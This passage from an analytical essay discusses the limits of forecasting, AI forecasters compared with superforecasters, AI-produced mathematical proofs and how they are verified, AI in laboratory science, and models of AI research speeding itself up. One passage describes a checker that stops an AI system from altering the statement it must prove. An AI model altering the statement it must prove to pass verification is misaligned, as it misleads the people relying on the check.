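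Even this is too optimistic, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the useful range of forecasts could therefore have a fixed limit. Suppose that measuring features half as large adds a day, the next halving adds half a day and the one after that adds a quarter of a day. However many halvings followed, the total gain would be less than two days. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks. It estimated that cutting today's initial errors tenfold would extend forecasts by up to five days, but by much less for thunderstorms.

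The two-week limit on weather forecasts still seems a reasonable estimate, though it comes from simulations rather than a proof. Vonich and Hakim (2025) got useful forecasts more than 30 days ahead from Google's AI model GraphCast, but only by adjusting its starting conditions to fit weather that had already happened, in 2020. The adjustments cut errors ten days ahead by 86% on average. The long range may also partly reflect a model that is less chaotic than the atmosphere, since Selz and Craig (2023) found that a similar AI model failed to reproduce the fast growth of very small errors.

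According to Heninger and Johnson, today's detailed weather forecasts become useless after about ten days. If the limit on such forecasts is about two weeks, better models and measurements could add several more days, but nobody could predict whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next spring, however good their reasoning. Forecasters can still predict averages, for example that London will be warmer in spring than in winter.

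### Scoring a forecast of human events

Questions about human affairs usually have a yes or no answer, and researchers score the forecast probabilities with the Brier score:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a government will fall by June, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it falls by then and 0.64 if it survives. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

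If the events that she rates at 80% happen 80% of the time, her average score on them is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Perhaps a better forecaster could tell which of these governments will survive and score less than 0.16. If nothing in the available evidence distinguishes them, 0.16 is the best possible score, and all of it is due to irreducible uncertainty. We can't tell from the score alone which of these is true, so people still disagree about how much forecasts can improve.

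### How much skill and training help

The best evidence on human skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, which entered thousands of volunteers in a forecasting tournament that American intelligence agencies funded between 2011 and 2015. Its organisers called the top 2% "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters could tell 300 days ahead which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

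Most of this advantage came from selecting talented people, giving them practice and letting them work together. Formal training contributed less, though *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) found that a course of about an hour, on topics such as base rates and common biases, improved Brier scores by 6–11% in each year of the tournament.

Anyone who in 2010 had taken the accuracy of ordinary forecasters as the limit of prediction would have been wrong by a wide margin.

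### AI forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, is the main comparison of AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions come from databases (for example, whether a share price will be higher in a month) and from prediction markets and similar platforms. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that the best model in 2025 had a Brier score of 0.101, worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

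The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that there was no statistically significant difference between the superforecasters' scores and those of systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several language models and uses another to weigh their reasoning. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

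The comparison has a serious weakness, because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of each group's questions, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, made the same objection in *Not So Fast*. The company has an interest in the answer, but the objection is right. In the spring, Good Judgment had also pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) that the best AI's Brier score on market questions was 0.059, about 50% higher than the superforecasters' 0.039.

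The human score on those questions also rests on little evidence. *The copier line*, a critique from August 2026, notes that only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved, compared with 521 database questions, yet the two sets count equally in the overall ranking. Because AI systems may use outside information, they can score well on market questions partly by staying close to the market price.

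The tournaments on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, avoid the problem of old human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, answers the same questions at the same time as the AI systems, and the AI systems can't see the Pros' answers. Metaculus then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the best AI systems, usually ten of them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists all the results so far:

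| Tournament | AI team's score against the Pros | Probability AI gave to what happened, relative to the Pros | Pros clearly ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% less | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% less | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% less | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% less | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1% less | No |
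| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% less | No |

The score is 100 times the average difference between the logarithms of the two teams' probabilities, and the third column converts it back. This is exact only for questions with a list of possible answers, because Metaculus scores numerical questions slightly differently.

The 2026 results are close to a tie, but the spring tournament had only 99 questions, so a real difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed. Individual Pros did better than individual AI systems. Nine of the ten beat every AI system in the spring, and four did in the summer. The combined forecast of all 274 AI systems in the summer scored −12.08, far worse than the combined forecast of the best ten.

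AI has done best in open competition. On September 5th 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth. But hundreds of people and programs enter, so luck plays a large part in who finishes first. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, Preseen, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than strict tests. Money won on prediction markets needs the same caution, because we tend to hear about the traders who won. Hindustan Times reports that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in the history of the market Kalshi.

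The best AI systems seem about as good as the best people at questions that resolve within months. There is much less evidence about how well they do on the questions governments most need to answer. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports that in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash, than on ordinary ones.

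A good conditional forecast still may not show what a policy causes. For example, voters may choose a party when the economy is already weak, so the party's election could predict a weak economy that its policies didn't cause. The institute is therefore testing AI on a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

Both people and machines have also been poor at forecasting progress in AI. In mid-2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, within the year. Alexander counts this among their failures. He also notes that some experts see the poor forecasts about AI as a single correlated mistake, since many of the questions depend on the same underlying trend.

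### Two results that suggest a low ceiling

If people and AI systems are both close to the limit, AI should soon stop improving. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) offers some support for a low limit. It compared prediction markets with simple statistical models on thousands of American football games and film releases. The football model used only home advantage and the two teams' win-loss records. The film model used the number of screens and Google search traffic. Although traders could use anything they knew, the markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than the models' for football and 6% smaller for films.

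In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander argues that leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so even excellent information reduces the forecast error only slightly. Adding the teams' records to a forecast based on home advantage had cut the error by 0.8 points, and the market cut it by another 0.4. On this view, the market's extra information reduced the error half as much as knowing which teams were playing and how good they were.

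Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the test on games between a winning team and a losing one, where the result is easier to predict. The error was 15.1 points using home advantage alone, 13.5 after adding the teams' records and about 13.0 using a market. In these games, the records reduced the error about three times as much as the market's other information did. This supports their claim that two or three facts provide most of the predictive power, at least in football.

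Alexander also points out that professional forecasters on Metaculus beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 Brier points, compared with 0.04 for markets in sport. This shows that world events are easier to predict than sport, but it has little bearing on Goel and colleagues' argument. Many questions about world events have an obvious answer, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, so a simple rule that nothing dramatic will happen would also do far better than a constant 50% forecast. Testing the argument requires comparing the professionals with a rule like that.

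The second result, on individual lives, comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) ran and described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration*. They gave 160 teams of researchers almost 13,000 pieces of information about each of 4,242 American families, collected between a child's birth and age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. The organisers withheld some of the answers to test the predictions.

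The best entries explained about a fifth of the variation in school grades and in material hardship, but only about a twentieth for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly more accurate than a regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status, and the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine. Many of the teams used modern machine learning, so better methods seem to have added very little.

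The scores may be low for several reasons. With three times as many variables as families, it is hard to learn which combinations matter, and asking a million families the same questions might allow better predictions. The survey may also have missed important facts. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 of the families and traced some errors to things the survey hadn't measured and others to events that happened after it. More thinking about the existing data can't supply data on more families, unmeasured facts or later events, though it can suggest what to measure next. As with recessions, how accurate predictions can get depends heavily on what information is available.

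### An estimate of the room left

Alexander tries to put a number on how much better than people AI could become. He uses a scale, based loosely on Metaculus results, where GPT-4 scores 0, the best professional forecasters about 35 and a perfect forecaster about 100. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally good forecasters, scores between 40 and 50. He uses three analogies for how far beyond the best people AI could go:

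| The gap between the best people and the best possible AI equals | AI's score | Its average forecast for events that happen, where a market has 50% | What it might typically forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The gap between simple models and markets in Goel and colleagues' study | 56 | 54% | 64% or 36% |
| The gap between professional forecasters and Samotsvety | 65 | 56% | 67% or 33% |
| The gap between the best human chess players and perfect play | 85 | 62% | 74% or 26% |

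The last column is not Alexander's, but it follows from his figures if the forecaster's probabilities are accurate. Suppose that where the market has 50%, it forecasts 0.5 + x in half of the cases and 0.5 − x in the other half. Among the events that happen, a share of 0.5 + x will have had the higher forecast, so the average is

(0.5 + x)² + (0.5 − x)² = 0.5 + 2x²

An average of 54% means that x is about 0.14. A forecaster who moves the market by four points on average would therefore typically disagree with it by about 14 points, and be right to, which makes the estimate more impressive than it sounds.

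Samotsvety's score in the second analogy may be too high. The analogy puts it at 50, which is 15 points above the professionals, and adds another 15 to estimate that AI would reach 65. The 50 comes from the team's own record, which Alexander calls something of an advertisement, and a reviewer suggested that 40 was more realistic. With a score of 40, the gap would be 5 points and AI would reach 45.

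The chess figure is even more sensitive to Samotsvety's score. Computers can now beat top players after giving up about 2.4 pawns. Alexander rounds this up to 3, which is three times the gap between the world champion and an average grandmaster. He equates that gap with the one between Samotsvety and the professionals. Adding three such gaps to Samotsvety's score gives 95 if that score is 50, but 55 if it is 40. Chess also involves no luck, so there is no particular reason to expect its ceiling to be as far above human skill as the ceiling in political forecasting.

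The conversion from scores to percentages is less of a problem. A Metaculus point normally means about 1% more probability assigned to what happens. Assuming a market score of 42, that would turn the three scores into 58%, 63% and 77%. But always answering 50% scores 69 points less than being certain of the right answer on the Metaculus scale, and 120 points less on Alexander's. Rescaling his points to match gives 54%, 57% and 64%, close to his own numbers.

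The first two analogies have a deeper weakness: they assume that the next improvement will be as large as a previous one, and they don't measure how much uncertainty is irreducible. Alexander doesn't claim that they do. He presents the post as a set of reference points, admits that his arithmetic is rough, and thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will far surpass top forecasters. With the changes above, the range runs from 45 to 95, which covers nearly everything between the best people today and perfect foresight.

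### Ceilings in human affairs

Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos may limit predictions of people as well as weather. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so tiny differences in a brain might sometimes grow into different decisions. If so, even an unlimited intelligence couldn't reliably predict what one person will do. They acknowledge that nobody knows whether the whole brain amplifies small differences in this way.

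Chaos in individuals wouldn't necessarily make large groups unpredictable. If a million voters each decide partly at random, the random parts mostly cancel out and the total is easy to predict. The argument is strongest where much depends on a few people or a chance event, such as an assassination attempt or the first human infection with a new virus. Heninger and Johnson also note that in some chaotic systems even the averages change unpredictably, and history may be like this.

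In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that this doesn't show people are close to reaching them. He cites a 1992 review by James Shanteau, which listed weather forecasters and chess masters among the experts who perform well, and intelligence analysts and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. Experts in the second group rarely get quick, clear feedback, so people may be furthest from the limits where they get the least practice. AI could practise more, because its developers can test it repeatedly on past questions while withholding later news. They would have to make sure that its training text doesn't already contain the answers.

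The Metaculus tournaments offer some direct evidence that forecasts could be better. In the spring of 2026, the Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the AI team tended to win by larger margins. The two teams therefore often gave different probabilities, though they would have agreed if both had made perfect use of much the same public information. At least one team, and probably both, could have forecast better with the information it had. AI forecasters still have ordinary faults, such as failing to open some web pages and misapplying the rules of probability, which Telling the Future predicts developers will fix.

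Small improvements in accuracy can be valuable, depending on the decision. Suppose a company can spend $50 million to protect itself against an event that would otherwise cost it $100 million. With a forecast of 50%, it expects to lose $50 million whether or not it buys the protection. A forecaster like the one in Alexander's first analogy would say 64% half the time and 36% the other half. The company would buy the protection at 64%, spending $50 million, and go without it at 36%, with an expected loss of $36 million. Its average cost would fall to $43 million, saving $7 million per decision. If the protection cost only $10 million, the company would buy it at either forecast, and the better forecaster would save it nothing.

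## Mathematics and laboratory science with AI

Forecasters often need more information rather than more thought. Pure mathematics comes closer than any other field to needing only thought, because proofs start from axioms that everyone already has and don't require surveys or experiments. In 2026, AI systems solved problems that had been open for decades, and the slow steps are now checking the proofs, understanding them and choosing problems worth solving. In laboratory science, AI saves researchers several hours a week, but they still have to wait for their experiments.

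### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom (not the economist of the same surname) lists on a website. In August 2026, 652 of them were unsolved. Some problems had attracted little attention and turned out to be easy once someone tried them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) therefore tested AI systems on 68 that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty.

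Each model had one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours of working time and no internet access. It had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the total to five:

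| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. Spending about eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. If solutions grow as a power of spending, the exponent is about 0.4, but two data points are far too few to establish it.

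Most of the money went on failed attempts. The cheapest solutions to the five problems together cost $1,586, less than 1% of the total. Knowing in advance which problems Astra could solve would have saved nearly all of the spending.

A better model seems to have helped more than a bigger budget. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI. OpenAI had published many of the new solutions on 6 October, in a collection produced by an unreleased model. The comparison is imperfect because we don't know how often that model tried and failed on the same problems.

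### How a computer checks a proof

Epoch required proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The person writing a proof first writes the statement to be proved in Lean, then a series of steps that must each follow from an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the whole proof if any step fails.

For example, a textbook can say that the square of an even number is obviously even. In Lean, the author has to show that if n = 2k then n² = 2 × (2k²), and each algebra rule this uses must already have a proof, usually in Lean's shared library.

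Epoch uses an additional program to check that an AI system has not changed the statement it was asked to prove. The program accepts a proof only if the submitted statement is identical to Epoch's own version and the proof uses no forbidden axioms.

A person still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose a conjecture is about positive integers, and whoever translates it forgets to exclude zero. If the statement is false for zero, an AI system could disprove the formal version and Lean would accept the disproof, but the real conjecture would remain open.

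Translating a proof can also be a huge job. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The paper could cite a deep result that Lean's library lacked, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it. Other translations have been much quicker. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model spent 88 hours finding the solution and 17 hours formalising and verifying it.

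But in that case a team under Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in the written paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians may therefore have a computer-checked proof that people struggle to follow, and another written for people that no computer has checked. The first already counts as progress on Bird's account, because it adds to knowledge, but on Dellsén's it counts only once it enables people to understand more.

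### The October manuscripts

OpenAI's collection contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Nearly every result came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report cited in The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

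Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives 9%, but this isn't a success rate, because a family can cover several results and OpenAI chose which ones were significant enough to publish. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately. Another manuscript claims that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros where the real part exceeds 7/8. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would lower that bound to 1/2 and reveal a great deal about prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who did this would instantly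 win a Fields Medal.

The first corrections came within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

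That left 719 manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, so those results are very unlikely to be wrong if the formal statements are right. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the others have been read and confirmed by mathematicians. Sutherland expects most to be correct or fixable, but also expects some errors, possibly serious, and worries mainly about the proofs without a Lean version. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of 38 of the families, lists several headline results that it did not independently check, including one on Hilbert's tenth problem, a famous question about which equations have solutions.

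Some manuscripts also rely on other manuscripts that nobody has verified. If each argument independently has a 90% chance of being right, a result that needs three of them has only a 73% chance.

OpenAI's next major claims were even harder to assess. On 26 October, it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

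### Why checking has become a bottleneck

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) calls verification "the expensive step", because AI can now produce papers much faster than people can referee them. The obvious remedy is to have AI referee them too, and the *Notes* describe one system that does this, OSVerify. One agent splits a proof into parts and looks for possible errors, and a second agent decides whether each error is real.

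OSVerify's developers tested it on 94 attempted proofs of research-level problems, 59 of them invalid, using deliberately weak language models. They required each method to reject no more than 5% of the valid proofs. Asking one model for a verdict caught none of the invalid proofs. A vote of 16 verdicts caught 36%, OSVerify caught 58%, and a specially trained version caught 62%.

How useful this is depends on how many of the proofs are valid to begin with. Suppose the best version checks 1,000 proofs, of which half are valid. It passes 475 valid proofs and about 190 invalid ones, so 28% of those it accepts are wrong. If only a tenth are valid, it passes 95 valid proofs and about 340 invalid ones, so 78% are wrong. As with screening for drugs, errors matter most when good candidates are rare, and valid proofs may well be rare on hard problems. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its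 hardest math test yet* (2026) reports that when mathematicians tested publicly available AI systems in June, the systems produced "copious amounts of garbage" along with their successes.

With stronger models, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that other leading models had missed in twelve rounds of checks. The *Notes* promote the tool, so these examples may be favourable ones. But they suggest that AI referees tend to overlook the same things. If so, adding more referees helps little, just as adding forecasters helps little when they all make the same mistakes.

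Lean avoids this problem, but somebody still has to understand the result before other mathematicians can build on it. If a specialist needed two weeks to work through each manuscript, the remaining 719 would take one person almost 29 years. The quality of the writing also varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other mathematicians better than earlier texts had.

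Mathematicians have begun to organise seminars and write their own explanations of the results, according to *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026). The essay argues that writing is part of mathematical research, because people clarify definitions and find new questions as they write. If so, a proof produced without this writing leaves some of the research undone.

### Choosing the problem

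Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and one of the 30 had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal proof, such as one in Lean, doesn't show that a result is new or that the question was important.

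The *Notes* include a small example of how the work may be divided in future. Two mathematicians had results on two problems, one about networks of shortest paths and one about billiards. One of them suggested to an AI system called Pharos that the problems might fit a common framework. In an hour or less, Pharos found a definition that covered both and wrote a manuscript. It also improved the numerical bounds. The mathematicians then spent much longer, several days, making the proof simpler and clearer.

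Hints from experts can also save computing time. On another problem, Pharos found a proof in about 20 hours without help and in under 12 when experts gave it hints at the start.

This division of labour may not last. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in OpenAI's collection were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably generated them itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. An AI system that can choose good problems would remove one bottleneck, but people would still have to decide which results deserved their attention, and they would have more results to sort through.

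### What scientists report about the laboratory

eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports the AI critic Gary Marcus's argument that success in mathematics is little evidence of ability in other kinds of reasoning. Mathematics offers right-or-wrong feedback and unlimited practice, neither of which is available in cancer research. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but someone has to make a protein and test it to find out whether it does what a model predicts.

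Two large studies in the autumn of 2026, both from companies that sell AI, examined how scientists use it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, analysed 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed over 600 scientists. The scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

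*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Of those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output.

An OpenAI study released in November covered more than 580,000 messages from 1,819 scientists. Over two thirds of the scientists had used ChatGPT to generate or refine ideas. In a separate survey, 251 scientists estimated that ChatGPT made research tasks nearly twice as fast, according to UA.News' *Over two-thirds of scientists used ChatGPT for ideas*. About 45% said they had to spend time checking or correcting its answers.

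The two estimates of time saved are compatible, though they sound very different. Suppose a scientist works 45 hours a week. If AI doubles the speed of some tasks and saves seven hours, those tasks used to take 14 hours, or about a third of the week. Her week's work now takes 38 hours, so in 45 hours she gets about 1.18 times as much done. If the AI did those tasks instantly, the figure would rise only to 1.45, a ceiling like the one in Jones's bottleneck model. If she instead has to spend a quarter of the seven saved hours on checking, the gain falls from 1.18 to about 1.13 times.

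Even these modest gains may be overestimates. They all depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI. The scientists in Google's study came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and those in OpenAI's had signed up for free access to ChatGPT. OpenAI also classified the messages automatically, without human checks, to protect users' privacy, as Al Bayan's *580 ألف رسالة تكشف أسرار استخدام العلماء لـChatGPT.. والنتائج مفاجئة* (2026) explains.

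In the same survey, about half of the scientists thought AI could bring some discoveries forward by three to six years, but neither study measured whether anyone had made more discoveries.

### Three times as many papers

A much larger study without this commercial interest looked at publications instead. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026 by Hao, Xu and colleagues, used a language model to identify which of 41 million natural science papers had used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics in AI-assisted research was nearly 5% narrower.

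AI is unlikely to have caused a threefold increase in output if it speeds up a scientist's weekly work by less than a fifth. Selection is a more likely explanation for most of the gap. Large, well-funded groups publish more and can also afford programmers and computers. Scientists who write many papers also have more chances to use AI in at least one of them.

This last effect can be large by itself. Suppose that AI has no effect on output, that half of all scientists write two papers and the other half write 20, and that each paper has a 5% chance of using AI. If scientists count as AI users once they have one such paper, the users will include 10% of the first group and 64% of the second. They will have written an average of about 17.6 papers, compared with about 7.1 for the others, so AI users would appear to be two and a half times as productive.

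Selection could also explain some of the narrowing. AI works best where data is plentiful, so AI-assisted papers would cluster around certain topics even if no scientist had changed subject. To measure the effect of AI, researchers would have to follow similar scientists who started using it at different times. Even then, some may have started because they had just won a large grant.

Other signs suggest that the narrowing is partly real. The scientists in Google's survey reported a shift towards safer questions. Elisabeth Bik, a research integrity consultant, warned after OpenAI's study that asking AI for ideas could concentrate research on popular topics. But the variety of phrases in paper titles was already shrinking after 2005, long before chatbots, so AI can't be the only cause.

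### An enzyme system and who discovered it

Even a single discovery can be hard to assess. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, Reuters reported. Enzymes are proteins that speed up chemical reactions, and new ones can be valuable in medicine and industry. In the New York Times article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, a research group in Copenhagen then said that it had been studying the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

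The two accounts can both be true, since a model can help with a discovery that rests mostly on other people's work. But they suggest very different returns on thinking. Counting only Claude's time, a few hours or days of reasoning produced a new enzyme system, but with the Copenhagen group's work included, the discovery took more than four years and Claude contributed at the end.

How much Claude contributed depends on how long the group would have needed without it. If the group was six months from the answer, Claude shortened a project of four and a half years to four, making it about 1.13 times as fast. If the group would never have found the answer, Claude made the discovery possible, though it still needed the group's findings. It's unclear from the public accounts which of these is closer to the truth, and the group itself may not know.

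Mathematicians have had similar disputes. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on Navier–Stokes, accused OpenAI of using their ideas, which the company denied. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August had used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

But in mathematics, other people can repeat the attempt. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, said that a public Claude model had reproduced roughly half of those ten results within 24 hours, with no internet access and only a generic prompt. An independent team would need to confirm this, but it is the right kind of test because it separates what a model can work out from what someone has just told it.

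One could try the same with the enzyme system by giving one copy of Claude only the papers published before the Copenhagen group began, and another copy both those papers and the group's findings. If only the second copy identified the system, its reasoning depended on the laboratory work. If the first copy also proposed it, better thinking might have saved much of the four years, but someone would still have had to make the enzymes and test whether they worked.

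## AI research carried out by AI

In most fields, such as corn breeding and cancer treatment, progress leaves the number of researchers much as it was. AI research could become an exception, because once AI systems can do the research, improving them also enlarges the workforce that makes the next improvement. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that this could compress years of progress into months or less, though they describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They include staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate this research, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

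### When progress speeds itself up

In the idea production function, A grows at a rate of α · S^λ · A^(−β), where S is research effort. Let A be the quality of AI software, for example how much work a chip can do with it. Suppose that AI systems do all of the research and the company has a fixed stock of chips, because building more takes years. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so S is proportional to A. Writing S = kA gives

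growth rate of A = α · k^λ · A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls even though the workforce keeps growing, because the remaining problems get harder too quickly. Researchers usually write the condition for rising growth as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

Suppose λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of software quality takes six months. If β is 1, r is 0.7 and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.5, r is 1.4 and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before.

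| | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 14 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 39 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 15 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

An r below 1 rules out runaway progress, but progress can still be large. Even with r at 0.7, the software becomes about 1,000 times better in 15 years without any more chips or people.

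Taken literally, the case with r = 1.4 reaches infinite quality in just under four years. Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as instantaneous. A company has to develop a system and put it to work before that system can help to build the next one. If each round takes some minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any period, so quality stays finite, though it can still grow faster than exponentially. Long training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. Companies can improve a model after training without starting again, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible this way.

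### Estimates of r for AI software

As with the economy-wide data, researchers can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort, without knowing λ and β separately.

The most widely used estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They measured effort by counting the people who had published papers in a field. The research group Forethought has published two other sets of estimates, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden. The newest estimate is in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published at the end of October 2026. Tadepalli divides the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency (about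 2.5 times) by the logarithm of yearly growth in staff (about 2.4 times).

| Software | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |
| Several fields | None given | 1–4 | Eth and Davidson |
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
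| Recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.5 | Tadepalli |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill themselves warn that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

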